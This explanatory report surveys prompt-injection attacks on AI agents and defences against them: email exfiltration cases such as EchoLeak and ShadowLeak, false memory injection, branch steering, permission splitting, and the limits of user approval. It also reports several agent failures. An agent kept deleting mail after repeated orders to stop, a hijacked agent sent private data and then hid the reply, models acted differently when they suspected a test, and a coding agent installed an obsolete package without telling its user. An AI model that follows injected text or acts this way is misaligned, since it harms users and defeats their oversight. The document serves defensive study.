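Developers report their own injection tests in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic states that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every reported injection test. Anthropic then qualifies this statement, so it does not establish a clear improvement across all the tests.

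It is also a comparison with the previous model, Opus 5, so it doesn't show how often an attacker would succeed. Gong and colleagues tested Opus 5 independently on document and code tasks. With three attempts per task, ordinary injections succeeded at least once on 2.4% of tasks, and attempts to cause a wrong result succeeded at least once on 19.2%. A successor could match Opus 5 on all of Anthropic's tests and still have this weakness, unless the tests cover it.

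Developers test models against adaptive attacks as well as fixed ones. According to Zhao and colleagues, the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 includes adaptive tests of coding, computer use and browsing, along with a benchmark called ART, which grew out of a competition with 1.8 million submitted attacks. Most of ART is private so that developers can't train on it. This makes a good score more meaningful, but it also prevents outsiders from examining the private attacks.

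Test results for a model alone can differ widely from those for the finished product. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent in coding and computer use without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The results are useful to developers who build on the bare model, but they may overstate the risk to people who use Anthropic's own app. Testing the complete product can hide a weakness in the model that the safeguards cover, and that weakness reappears when another company uses the model without them.

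A model's name does not always show which of these a figure describes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology.

Both models released in November suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, even a well-designed injection test could make it look safer than it would be in a user's real inbox.

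### What both sides can accept

A low attack success rate means little unless we know the attacker's goal, what they knew about the defence, how many attempts they had and whether they could revise them. Even a demanding test gives only a lower bound on how often attacks can succeed, because someone else may find a better attack.

Sceptics can accept that training can make a model harder to hijack with injections it has never seen, without making it much less useful.

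How much protection is enough depends on what the agent can do. Two hijacked tasks in 40 might be tolerable if the worst outcome is a newsletter in the wrong folder, which the user can move back. The same rate would be unacceptable for an agent that can send the user's bank statements to a stranger. None of these studies shows that training alone can bring that rate to zero against a strong attacker. Both sides therefore have reason to want a check outside the model on actions the user cannot undo, even if they disagree about whether training will improve faster than attacks.

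## How much of an open-ended task survives strict limits?

A check outside the model enforces limits that someone has to set before the agent reads anything a stranger could have written. Setting them is easy for "forward Friday's timetable to Sam" but much harder for "tidy my inbox", because the agent learns that a bill is overdue or a client wants an answer only by opening the emails. Supporters of strict limits think most useful work can still be bounded in advance. Critics such as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that on longer jobs an agent has to act on what it reads.

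*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defences against injections, sorts requests by how much they leave to outside content. Some requests name the action and every detail, while others leave some details open, as when a user asks the agent to pay a bill whose amount and payee are in a file. In the most open kind, the outside content determines the action itself, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. Defences worked less well on requests that left more open.

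### Six operations in one inbox

"Tidy my inbox" involves all these kinds of work. The table assumes that the software can trust the date and the sender's address, which the mail service supplies, but not the text of the message.

| Operation | Can a plan made in advance do it? | Untrusted value it needs | What the user loses if that value may not influence the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Yes | What the message is about | Sorting by topic, though not by sender or date |
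| Archive | Yes | Whether the message still needs attention | Any distinction between an old newsletter and an old unpaid bill from the same sender |
| Summarise | Yes | The whole text | The summary |
| Unsubscribe | Yes, if she chooses the senders | The link or address the sender supplied | Unsubscribing, though a filter can hide the newsletters |
| Reply to a known contact | Partly, since it can fix the recipient | The contact's question | Anything beyond an acknowledgement |
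| Act on a request in an email | No | The action and its details | The task |

An agent needs very little information from an email to label or archive it. If a model reads each message separately, as in the map-reduce pattern, a malicious email can only cause that email to be misfiled. A summary has to depend on the email's text, but the software can ensure that only the user receives it.

Unsubscribing is harder to limit because the link can lead anywhere. A rule that it must lead to the sender's own website would reject many legitimate newsletters, whose unsubscribe links go to a mailing company's site. Filtering out the sender's emails is a good substitute for most people, even though the sender keeps sending them.

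Strict limits begin to cause problems when an agent has to reply to messages. Suppose a colleague, Priya, asks which hotel the user has booked for a conference. The plan can fix Priya as the recipient, but her question determines what the agent looks up. If the question isn't allowed to influence the search, the agent can only tell her that the user will get back to her.

For the last operation, a plan to "open the email and do what it asks" sets no limit. The user could approve a short list of actions in advance, such as accepting meetings, and let emails trigger only those. For some other requests, such as the refund claim, the agent could decide by checking a reliable record. It has to refer the rest back to the user.

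### What strict limits cost in tests

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, measured the drawbacks of a plan that cannot be revised. Their system calls the planning model once per request, before any tool runs. A program then checks how data would move through the plan. If the plan lets untrusted data drive a protected action, the system ends the request without trying another plan, because repeated attempts could eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes the check.

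On AgentDojo, these checks reduced the tested attack's success rate to zero but also lowered the share of tasks completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang explain that many legitimate tasks require the agent to act on outside data. Their software therefore rejected plans that would have done exactly what the user wanted.

An open-ended task could lose more. In *AgentDyn* (2026), some third-party instructions are helpful, and filters that could not tell these from malicious ones reduced utility to nearly zero. ROPE had a smaller loss of ten percentage points on the same benchmark.

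### Agents that operate a screen

An agent that clicks through windows seems to be the worst case for advance planning, because the planner cannot predict what the screen will show, and the same click might open a tab or confirm a payment.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applies a version of CaMeL to computer use. The planner writes a branch for each situation it expects, such as a cookie banner covering the page, and a second model looks at the screen to supply the information the program needs. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four for AgentDojo tasks, and about half of each plan was fallbacks that a given run never used.

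Foerster and colleagues report that their approach kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when a task counted as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. With a single attempt, the figure was 28%. They conclude that computer tasks often depend less on what the agent reads than they appear to, because the same routines recur everywhere. But they also name dependence on what the agent reads as the main limit on their approach. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) similarly recommends full advance plans for structured, predictable sites and step-by-step planning where the next action depends on user-generated content.

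An attacker can also exploit a fixed plan by changing what the screen shows, steering the agent into a branch the planner wrote for a different situation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster et al., 2026) found that this worked in 89.5% of cases against a plan-first agent without further protection. The paper's system, COBRA, attaches limits to each branch, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. No attack in the paper's benchmark succeeded against COBRA. But the benchmark counts an attack as successful when it breaks the limits in force, so this result is better evidence that the software enforces its limits than that the planner chose the right ones.

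The researchers measured usefulness separately on 361 desktop tasks, with up to five attempts at each:

| Model operating the screen | Ordinary agent | With COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 42.1% | 25.5% |
| UI-TARS, a small model | 23.5% | 36.8%, with GPT-5 as planner |

The small model improved because it gained a much stronger planner, so the top two rows are a better guide to how much the limits reduce performance. With Sonnet 5, the loss was greatest in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc, where completed tasks fell from 35 to 14 out of 47. Completed tasks fell from 34 to 16 out of 93 on work spanning several applications, and only from nine to eight out of 15 in the email program Thunderbird. The Thunderbird sample is too small to show that the limits have little effect on email tasks.

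COBRA inspects web requests and calls to approved tools. It does not inspect the route desktop email programs usually use to send mail, and it cannot determine the meaning of free text on any route. If a plan includes a reply, COBRA's limits therefore do not control what the reply reveals.

### False data without an instruction

Strict limits can also fail when the agent follows the right plan but relies on false information. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that contain no instruction to the agent in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. The agent treats the attacker's text as information from the mail service or the agent's own software. In their email example, the agent attributes the attacker's message to a trusted person and continues the user's task on that basis.

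The researchers added 108 such attacks to AgentDojo and tested an agent running on GPT-5.2. With no added defence, ordinary injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and false data 49.1% of the time. The model had evidently learned to resist injected instructions but not to check whether a sender's name was genuine.

| Defence | False-data attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
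| None | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable codes in the names of data fields, which an attacker cannot easily imitate | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL with its strictest tracking of data | 0% | 36.5% |

Two defences cut successful attacks by roughly half while lowering utility by three to five percentage points. That trade-off is good for an agent that files newsletters, but a 22% attack success rate is still far too high for one that sends money. The only defence that stopped every attack also made the agent fail at most of its ordinary work.

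Fixing the plan in advance helped little on its own. IsolateGPT, which works this way, still let through 40.7% of the 108 attacks. A filter trained to recognise injections detected none of them.

A simple remedy for part of the problem in an inbox is to take the sender's identity from the mail service, as ROPE does, and never from a model's reading of the message. This would not help if a genuine sender lies. *PIArena* (2026) points out that when the attacker's aim matches the user's task, an attack can consist only of disinformation, which a defence that looks for instructions cannot catch.

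### Dividing the job

Defenders of strict limits can accept these results but argue that they come from asking one agent to do too much. Many useful tasks are narrow, and a broad one can be split into narrow ones, each with its own permissions. For example, one agent could read strangers' mail but be unable to send anything, while another could send replies without having read most of the mail.

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, tested this idea on agents that repair software. A coordinating agent delegates to three others, which run the tests, edit the code and check the repair. Before any of them opens a file, a language model reads the user's request and the list of file names and proposes the most permissions the whole job may need. Ordinary software then locks that limit and gives each agent part of it. If someone plants a message in the test results calling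 for a change to the code, it reaches an agent that can run tests but cannot edit.

The experiment covered five small repairs, with the injection in one of five places. Each arrangement of permissions had 75 runs:

| Permissions | Runs in which the attack took effect | Repairs completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the user can do | 47 | 72 | 145 seconds |
| A standard list of forbidden actions | 46 | 70 | 140 seconds |
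| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 | 68 | 194 seconds |
| Separate permissions for each agent | 3 | 68 | 316 seconds |

The bottom two rows are the most useful comparison. Giving each agent its own permissions prevented most of the remaining attacks without reducing the number of repairs. Runs took longer, with a median of 208 seconds, partly because agents often repeated a blocked action. Five runs reached the 15-minute limit.

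Of the seven failures with separate permissions, two occurred because the ceiling left out a permission the repair needed. In two others, the agent running the tests found the right correction, but it never reached the agent that could make it. In the remaining three, the agents fixed the bug but then ran out of time.

These results support the defenders on narrow tasks. But each job had one bug and a test that showed when it was fixed, and the file names gave the planner a fairly good idea of what the work would involve. A planner has less information about an inbox, because strangers write the subject lines. If it must avoid their text, it has only the user's request, her folder names and her address book.

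### Narrower authority at each handover

An agent that hands part of a job to a helper could pass on more power than the helper needs. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a monitor outside the model. Each permission specifies its holder, its purpose, the kinds of data and operations it covers, the allowed recipients, and how many further handovers are allowed. A helper's permission can keep or narrow these terms but never widen them. If the user cancels the job, every permission derived from it ends too.

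The researchers also prove a limit on any such monitor. Suppose the user lets her agent answer Priya using her work email, and the agent proposes one of two replies:

- The first gives the name of the hotel.
- The second contains a confidential discussion of a colleague's salary.

Suppose an agent sends Priya two messages, one answering her and one containing the salary discussion. Both have the same purpose and carry the same kind of data. A monitor that ignores the content and length of messages cannot distinguish them. It must allow the first because the user wants Priya to have an answer, so it also allows the second. Anyone who can read Priya's mail can then read the salary discussion.

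The argument resembles Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem about situations an agent cannot tell apart, except that here the missing information is available and the monitor doesn't check it. Its designer could add a check on content or limit how much information a reply can carry. If the agent must choose among *k* standard replies, the wording of one reply can reveal at most log₂ *k* bits. Eight standard replies allow three bits, which is enough to accept or decline a meeting but too little to name most hotels and far too little to discuss a salary.

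In a test of five office workflows with a small open model, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in nine with it. Those nine were all of the attacked runs in the code-review workflow, the only one where the approved destination, a publicly visible comment, was open to outsiders. With the monitor, no data leaked in the email workflow, but its only approved destination was the user. A mail agent that answers other people is closer to the code-review case.

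In a scripted version of the test, a simple list of approved recipients allowed leaks just as often as DelegateGuard did. DelegateGuard was better at stopping agents from working on cancelled tasks or sending the wrong data to an approved recipient. A program that searched outgoing messages for the secret prevented every leak but let only 20% of legitimate tasks through, because it also blocked disclosures the user wanted. DelegateGuard also depends on the original permission. When the researchers added one unnecessary outside recipient to that permission, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded.

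### A divided inbox

Applied to "tidy my inbox", the defenders' proposal might give the work to several agents with these limits:

1. A sorter reads one message at a time and can label or archive that message.
2. A summariser has no tools, and its text goes only to the user.
3. An agent for newsletters filters the senders she has picked and opens no links.
4. A replier sees one conversation and her free hours, and can write only to the known contact in that conversation.
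5. Any other request goes on a list for her to decide.

This arrangement would handle much of an ordinary inbox. The replier could arrange a meeting with Priya but could not tell her the name of the hotel, because the booking is in another email. If the user let it search the whole mailbox, a single agent would again have private data, other people's text and the ability to send.

The agents would also have to keep track of where their results came from. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who has her agent save the details of an invoice on Monday, including an attacker's account number, and on Tuesday tells it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". Her second request is genuine and names the action, but the account number is as unsafe as it was on Monday. Their system stores a security label with each saved result and checks the label again before using the result.

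How much work comes back to the user depends on the kind of mail she gets. Someone whose inbox is mostly newsletters and receipts would hardly notice the fifth item, but a manager whose colleagues write mainly to ask for things would find most of her inbox on that list.

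## Can users notice a changed goal and stop the agent?

Every defense against goal hijacking leaves some decisions to the user. A trained model should ask her before it acts on a doubtful instruction, a control such as OpenAI's Safe Url may ask her to confirm the data the agent is about to send, and an agent that cannot tell a genuine refund claim from a forged one has to refer the claim to her. These checks protect her only if she notices a problem in time to act on it.

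### Four ways to supervise an agent

| Form of supervision | When the user steps in | What she sees | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Before a consequential action | The proposed action and some of its details | Why the agent proposed it |
| Review of a log | After the task | A list of actions, or the agent's own account of them | Anything the list or account leaves out |
| An order to stop | While the agent is working | Whatever the agent displays as it goes | Actions that finished before she looked |
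| Undo | After she discovers a mistake | The result, such as a missing email | Mistakes that leave no trace in her account |

An approval screen showing the recipient and the text would have revealed the resignation letter in OpenAI's demonstration. It would help less with an invoice whose account number an attacker had changed, because the user expects to make that payment. Some actions also look harmless until the user sees what the agent did earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) therefore proposes a screen that links each request to the agent's earlier actions and shows their combined effect.

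A log can come from the harness or the model. The harness runs every tool call, so it can record them all. The model writes the agent's closing summary with the attacker's instructions still in its context, so those instructions can influence the summary as well as the actions. The summary might list twelve archived newsletters and omit the bank statement that the agent forwarded. The user could check her sent folder, but an agent that can move mail to the trash can also remove the forwarded copy.

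### A false memory from one email

Many personal agents keep notes about their user, such as her preferences and contacts, and load the most important ones into the model's context at the start of every session. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single email could add a false note without the user finding out. They call this attack stealth memory injection, and they built a program, MemGhost, to write the malicious emails. The Hacker News describes one test case in which the false note said that the user's daily sending limit on Zelle, a US payment service, had risen to $10,000.

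The researchers placed one malicious email among ordinary ones in a test inbox and had the agent check the mail. In a later session, they asked a question that the email's false note could affect. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent saved the note, gave no sign of this in its visible reply, and later behaved differently. Language models judged the results.

The experiment used 56 cases that were not used to develop the attack. In background runs, the agent checked the mail on a schedule. In the other runs, the user asked it to check and saw the reply. The table's last column covers a more careful user, who also told the agent to report what it had checked and done.

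| Agent | Background run | User sees the reply | User also asks what the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 | 87.5% | 75.0% | 1.8% |
| An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, with Sonnet 4.6 | 71.4% | 48.2% | 23.2% |

Asking for a report is an easy habit to adopt, and with OpenClaw it cut the attack's complete successes from 42 cases to one. But OpenClaw still saved the false note in 38 of the 56 cases, so the user would have had to spot it in the reply and remove it. With Sonnet 4.6, the attack stayed hidden and took effect in 13 cases even when the user asked for a report.

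MiniMax-M2.5 saved the false note in 98% of the runs where the user could see the reply, but the full attack succeeded in only 21%, mainly because the model printed its intermediate reasoning in the chat, where users could notice the attack. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues expect such attacks to become harder to notice as agents get better at keeping their intermediate work out of the chat.

These rates apply to false notes that the researchers already knew could work. They put each of 200 candidate notes directly into OpenClaw's memory, kept the 108 that changed its behaviour, and drew the 56 test cases from those. An attacker using a different false note might succeed less often.

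The study also assumed the email had reached the inbox, so it did not test spam filters. On 16 July 2026, its first author told The Hacker News that the team had since sent the emails through ordinary Gmail. Gmail filtered some of them, but in more than half the cases the agent still saved the false note without telling the user. The team had not yet published that test.

OpenClaw's developers objected that the study had ignored their security guidance. They advise operators to have a separate agent, without access to memory, files or the command line, read untrusted mail and pass only a summary to the main agent. This resembles Willison's dual LLM pattern and should make the attack harder. But if a false statement survives in the summary, the main agent could still save it.

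### An order to stop

Summer Yue, a Meta researcher, noticed that her agent, OpenClaw, was deleting her email. No attacker was involved. According to her February 2026 posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she had told it to check her inbox and suggest what it would archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

Yue's instruction to get her approval for each change had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, and she told another user that this success had made her overconfident, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the running text because the model's context is full. Yue says the agent lost her instruction during this step. The software had no separate record of it.

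Compaction may not be the whole explanation. Yue had earlier deleted instructions to be proactive from the agent's files, but she wasn't sure she had found them all.

Her screenshot shows four messages sent from 6:00 to 6:03 p.m. She first asked the agent what it was doing and then ordered it to stop three times, the last time in capitals. It kept running commands that moved old mail to the trash. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed all the processes there.

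A typed order stops an agent only if the harness passes it to the model before the next action and the model then follows it. The screenshot does not show which step failed. Killing the processes required neither step, because nothing could send another command to the mail service without the harness.

A user whose agent runs on a provider's servers can't stop it by turning off her own computer. She would need a stop button that halts the harness itself, or she could withdraw the agent's access in her Google account. It would be sensible to find out where these controls are before starting a large job.

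Afterwards, the agent apologised and said it had saved a hard rule to its memory that it must show a plan and get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule should last longer than an instruction in a chat. But the model may still fail to follow it, and MemGhost's emails can alter this kind of memory.

### How often people approve

If the harness itself had blocked each deletion until Yue approved it, compaction could not have removed the requirement. Her protection would then have depended on how carefully she read the requests.

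The best published figures come from Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic gave the figure as 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high rate does not by itself show carelessness. Users did reject 39% of the plans that Claude submitted for approval, but they may have done so because they disliked the approach, not because they considered it dangerous.

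Many users also turn off permission prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them. Experience seems to make this more likely. In an earlier Anthropic study, reported in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which would suit an agent handling an inbox only if the user were watching it.

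Software practitioners interviewed and surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts out of habit, tiredness or lack of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

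### Whether people catch a bad action

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study to measure attention directly. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

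The testers were not working on their own projects, and people might take more care with their own files. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it used the study to support replacing manual approval with an automated check. Even so, the artificial setting probably doesn't explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the setting was the same throughout.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, studied hijacked agents. They had 303 people each do three of nine realistic tasks with an agent's help, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, without telling them that the agent was compromised. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

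People noticed 8.6% of the time when they got only a general warning at the start. This rose to 20% with a reminder beside every reply, and to 25% with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's output was suspicious. The paper gives two conflicting sets of group sizes, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low overall rate of noticing. People who had been highly confident that they could spot problems did no better than the rest.

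In the email job, the compromised agent sent a reply containing private information and then deleted the reply. People noticed in 9.3% of cases with the general notice and 15% with the interrupting alert. The alert helped much more in a web search job, where it raised the rate from 9.8% to 50%. Li and colleagues suggest this is because people could verify a search result quickly, whereas judging whether an email was authentic took more effort than they could spare.

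Warnings can even backfire. Some people who missed the attack said the alerts made them feel safer, because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them.

### Replacing the user with a program

Anthropic's answer is the automated check in auto mode, which blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the coding study, or 89%. The testers refused six of the commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have raised the total only to 943.

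The program has trouble with vague requests. In Anthropic's test on 52 real actions that went beyond what a user wanted, it let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the program had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it interpreted a request to clean something up more broadly than the user meant, and "Tidy my inbox" could be misread in the same way.

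An outside company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 injection attack scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the same attacks succeeded on average only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how much the extra check added. The attacks had also been optimised against an older model.

Anthropic does not recommend auto mode as a replacement for careful human review when the stakes are high. It compares auto mode with users who approve prompts without carefully reviewing them, which the evidence above suggests most users do after the first few dozen.

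### What ten seconds per request costs

Suppose a mail agent asks for approval 60 times a day and the user spends 10 seconds on each request:

60 × 10 seconds = 600 seconds = 10 minutes

In ten seconds, she can read the recipient and subject line. Reading the message being answered as well would take a minute per request, or an hour a day, and the agent might then save her little time.

The agent could ask about fewer actions. The numbers in this table are invented to show the trade-off:

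| The agent asks before | Requests a day | Time at 10 seconds each | Actions nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change to the mailbox | 60 | 10 minutes | 0 |
| Sending or deleting anything | 20 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 40 |
| Writing to someone new | 5 | 50 seconds | 55 |

The zero in the first row assumes that she reads all 60 requests. If she behaves like the testers in Anthropic's study, most harmful actions will still get through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of reviewer fatigue to argue that asking for approval of every action can be less safe than asking for fewer approvals, because each request leaves the reviewer with less attention for the next. This result was calculated, not observed in people, but the testers' declining performance is consistent with it.

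A rough calculation shows what a shorter list would have to achieve. Let *c* be the share of harmful actions that the agent asks about and *d* the chance that the user refuses a harmful request when she sees it. The share she stops is

*c* × *d*

If the agent asks about everything, *c* is 1, and at the testers' overall rate for *d*, she stops 13.6% of harmful actions. If it asks only five times a day, she might do as well as the testers did early in a session, when *d* was about 17%. She would then stop more harmful actions than if it asked about everything, as long as *c* is above 0.136 ÷ 0.17, or 80%. So it matters a good deal which five requests the agent chooses. A list limited to new recipients would miss an agent that sends a false answer to a regular client or moves an overdue bill to the trash.

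Fewer requests would also leave her time to read each one properly. Reading five requests for a minute each takes half as long as reading 60 for ten seconds each.

### Actions the user can undo

An agent doesn't need to ask before making many changes to a mailbox if the user can reverse them. Moving a message to the trash clears it from the inbox, as permanent deletion would, but the user can restore it. Claude's Gmail connector can move messages to the trash but can't permanently delete them. Yue's screenshot shows OpenClaw also moving mail to the trash, so she may have been able to recover much of it.

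Undo takes the user's time only when the agent makes a mistake, unlike approval, which takes time for every action. Suppose the agent moves 40 messages a day to the trash. Approving each one at 10 seconds would take the user 6 minutes 40 seconds. If one message in 200 is a mistake and restoring it takes her two minutes, she spends an average of 24 seconds a day on repairs. Undo takes much less time here, provided that she notices the mistakes.

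That condition is serious because a user who never learns that a bill arrived has no reason to look for it in the trash, and Gmail empties the trash after 30 days. An attacker could also use a reversible action to gain time, for example by having the agent hide a bank's warning until the money has gone. A daily list from the harness of everything the agent moved, with the senders' names and a button to restore each message, would help with both problems. The user would still have to read the list, but she could review all the changes together once a day.

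Delaying some actions makes them reversible. If the agent saves a reply as a draft or holds it for an hour, the user can change it before anyone else sees it. The delay hardly matters for a thank-you note, but it could make a reply useless if it confirms a meeting that starts in half an hour.

Memory is harder to repair. A user can delete a false note once she finds it, but that won't undo a payment she made because of it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recommend recording where each saved note came from, logging every change, and asking the user before the agent saves anything sensitive. OpenClaw told The Hacker News that it was considering similar controls for outside content. A record of sources would at least let the user remove every note that came from a particular email.

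A user cannot take back a bank statement once a stranger has read it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts show whether the user could recover from an action, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation if she could not. In an inbox, the agent could label, archive or trash messages without a prompt, but the user would see a prompt that is hard to click through if the agent tried to forward a document to someone she had never written to.

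## Attacks on agents in everyday use

Strict limits and approval prompts inconvenience the user every day, whether or not anyone attacks her agent. How much inconvenience is justified depends partly on how often attacks succeed outside tests, and nobody has a reliable figure for that. The public record includes flaws that researchers demonstrated and vendors repaired, malicious text with no identified victim, and a few attacks that did damage.

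News reports often describe all of these as incidents. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026), for example, repeats a security company's list of "real" cases. One is ForcedLeak, in which text submitted through a web form made Salesforce's agent leak customer records. In another, a coding agent deleted a company's production database with no attacker involved.

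### Flaws that researchers found

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim discovered that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's confidential information. They called the flaw EchoLeak. Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail and files she can open. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe the attack from the outsider's email to the leak:

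1. The outsider sends the employee an email containing instructions for Copilot.
2. She later asks Copilot a question about her work.
3. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents and follows the instructions.
4. When her screen displays the answer, the software automatically sends confidential details to the attacker.

The employee had asked Copilot to do a search, and the attack used her permission to read company files. At most, she would have noticed what looked like a broken image. Copilot could not send email by itself, but that restriction did not stop the data from leaking.

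Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published it in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Reddy and Gujral still call EchoLeak the first known case of someone weaponising prompt injection to steal data from a working product, though they describe a demonstration. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Both scores measure how bad an attack could be, not how many have occurred.

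The security company Radware gave the name ShadowLeak to an attack on ChatGPT's deep research agent. The user had connected the agent to Gmail and the web, and asked it to research the day's emails. One of them came from the attacker. It looked like office correspondence and falsely claimed authority over employee records, and it induced the agent to take an employee's name and address from another message and send them to an outside website. The user saw no sign of this, and security software run by the user's employer could not have detected it because the data left from OpenAI's servers. The same email worked in half of OpenAI's tests. OpenAI credits only "external security researchers", but its example has the same email text and user request as Radware's *ShadowLeak*.

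Radware claims a 100% success rate. Neither Radware nor OpenAI gives the number of attempts, and they may have tested different versions of the email, since Radware wrote several. Radware was also inviting readers to try a product that protects agents, and OpenAI had its own product's reputation to consider.

OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about seven weeks after Radware reported it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* says the case is not evidence of a campaign against the public. The case still appears in an international incident monitor, and OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) explains that the flaw could have led to harm. A count of the entries in such a database therefore includes some repaired flaws as well as attacks.

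Other flaws remain unpatched. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) reports on research by Glow Labs into MCP servers, programs that give agents extra tools through a common standard. Glow found coding agents installing servers abandoned by their maintainers. One has a flaw that would let an injection run any command on a developer's computer, even if the developer had approved only web browsing. In one session, an agent read a notice that a package was obsolete, installed it anyway and did not tell the user.

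People and programs have downloaded the abandoned packages more than 17.3 million times since July 2025. These downloads indicate exposure to the flaws, but nobody has yet seen an attacker exploit them.

### Malicious text with no known victim

Several companies have found malicious text for agents outside the laboratory. None of them identified a particular victim, so the table describes what would happen if an agent followed the text:

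| Where the text was | What the user would have delegated | Permission the attacker would have used | What the user would have seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Reading or summarising the web | Browsing, or in a few cases access to files | Anything from a slanted recommendation to missing files |
| A phishing email | Summarising the inbox | Reading mail and writing the summary | A summary that calls a fraudulent email genuine or urgent |
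| Tools for agents | Whatever job she installed the tool for | Any access the agent already had | Possibly nothing unusual |

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion web pages. Google's researchers looked for known injection phrases, had Gemini classify the matches, and then checked the results by hand. Most of the text that the phrase search found was educational material about prompt injection.

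Many of the actual injections were pranks, such as telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include helpful context, while others wanted agents to recommend their business or stay off the site. Google found a small number of injections that tried to steal data, and several sites with commands to delete the reader's files. It judged these attempts crude and attributed most to individuals running experiments or pranks.

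Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the number of pages, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The archive also omits most social media and contains no private email. A few days after Google's post, AI News (2026) reported that web pages were "actively hijacking enterprise AI agents", though Google had not found this. Google sells AI agents and security services, and it ended its post by saying it was prepared for the threat.

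*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Barracuda, which sells email protection, analysed a phishing email aimed at both the reader and her AI assistant. The email carried an attachment that could lead to stolen passwords or malware. If the reader overlooked it, hidden instructions could make her assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent.

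This attack works even if the assistant cannot send or delete messages or make payments, because the assistant passes on a false priority and the user acts on it. A summariser with no tools, otherwise one of the safest designs for an inbox, would still be exposed.

Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, so its example shows that criminals are trying the technique but not how likely a user is to receive such an email. The company may be able to estimate this, since it analysed more than 3.1 billion emails in January 2026 for another study, according to ITdaily's *AI and phishing-as-a-service drive email attacks upward in 2026*. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) advertises the company's products as adapting to threats that include prompt injection.

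The largest count comes from Ox Security, another security vendor. It analysed 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026, including MCP servers and skills (written instructions that teach an agent a task). Among the components Ox flagged, prompt injection or tool poisoning appeared in 22% of the MCP servers and 26% of the skills, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

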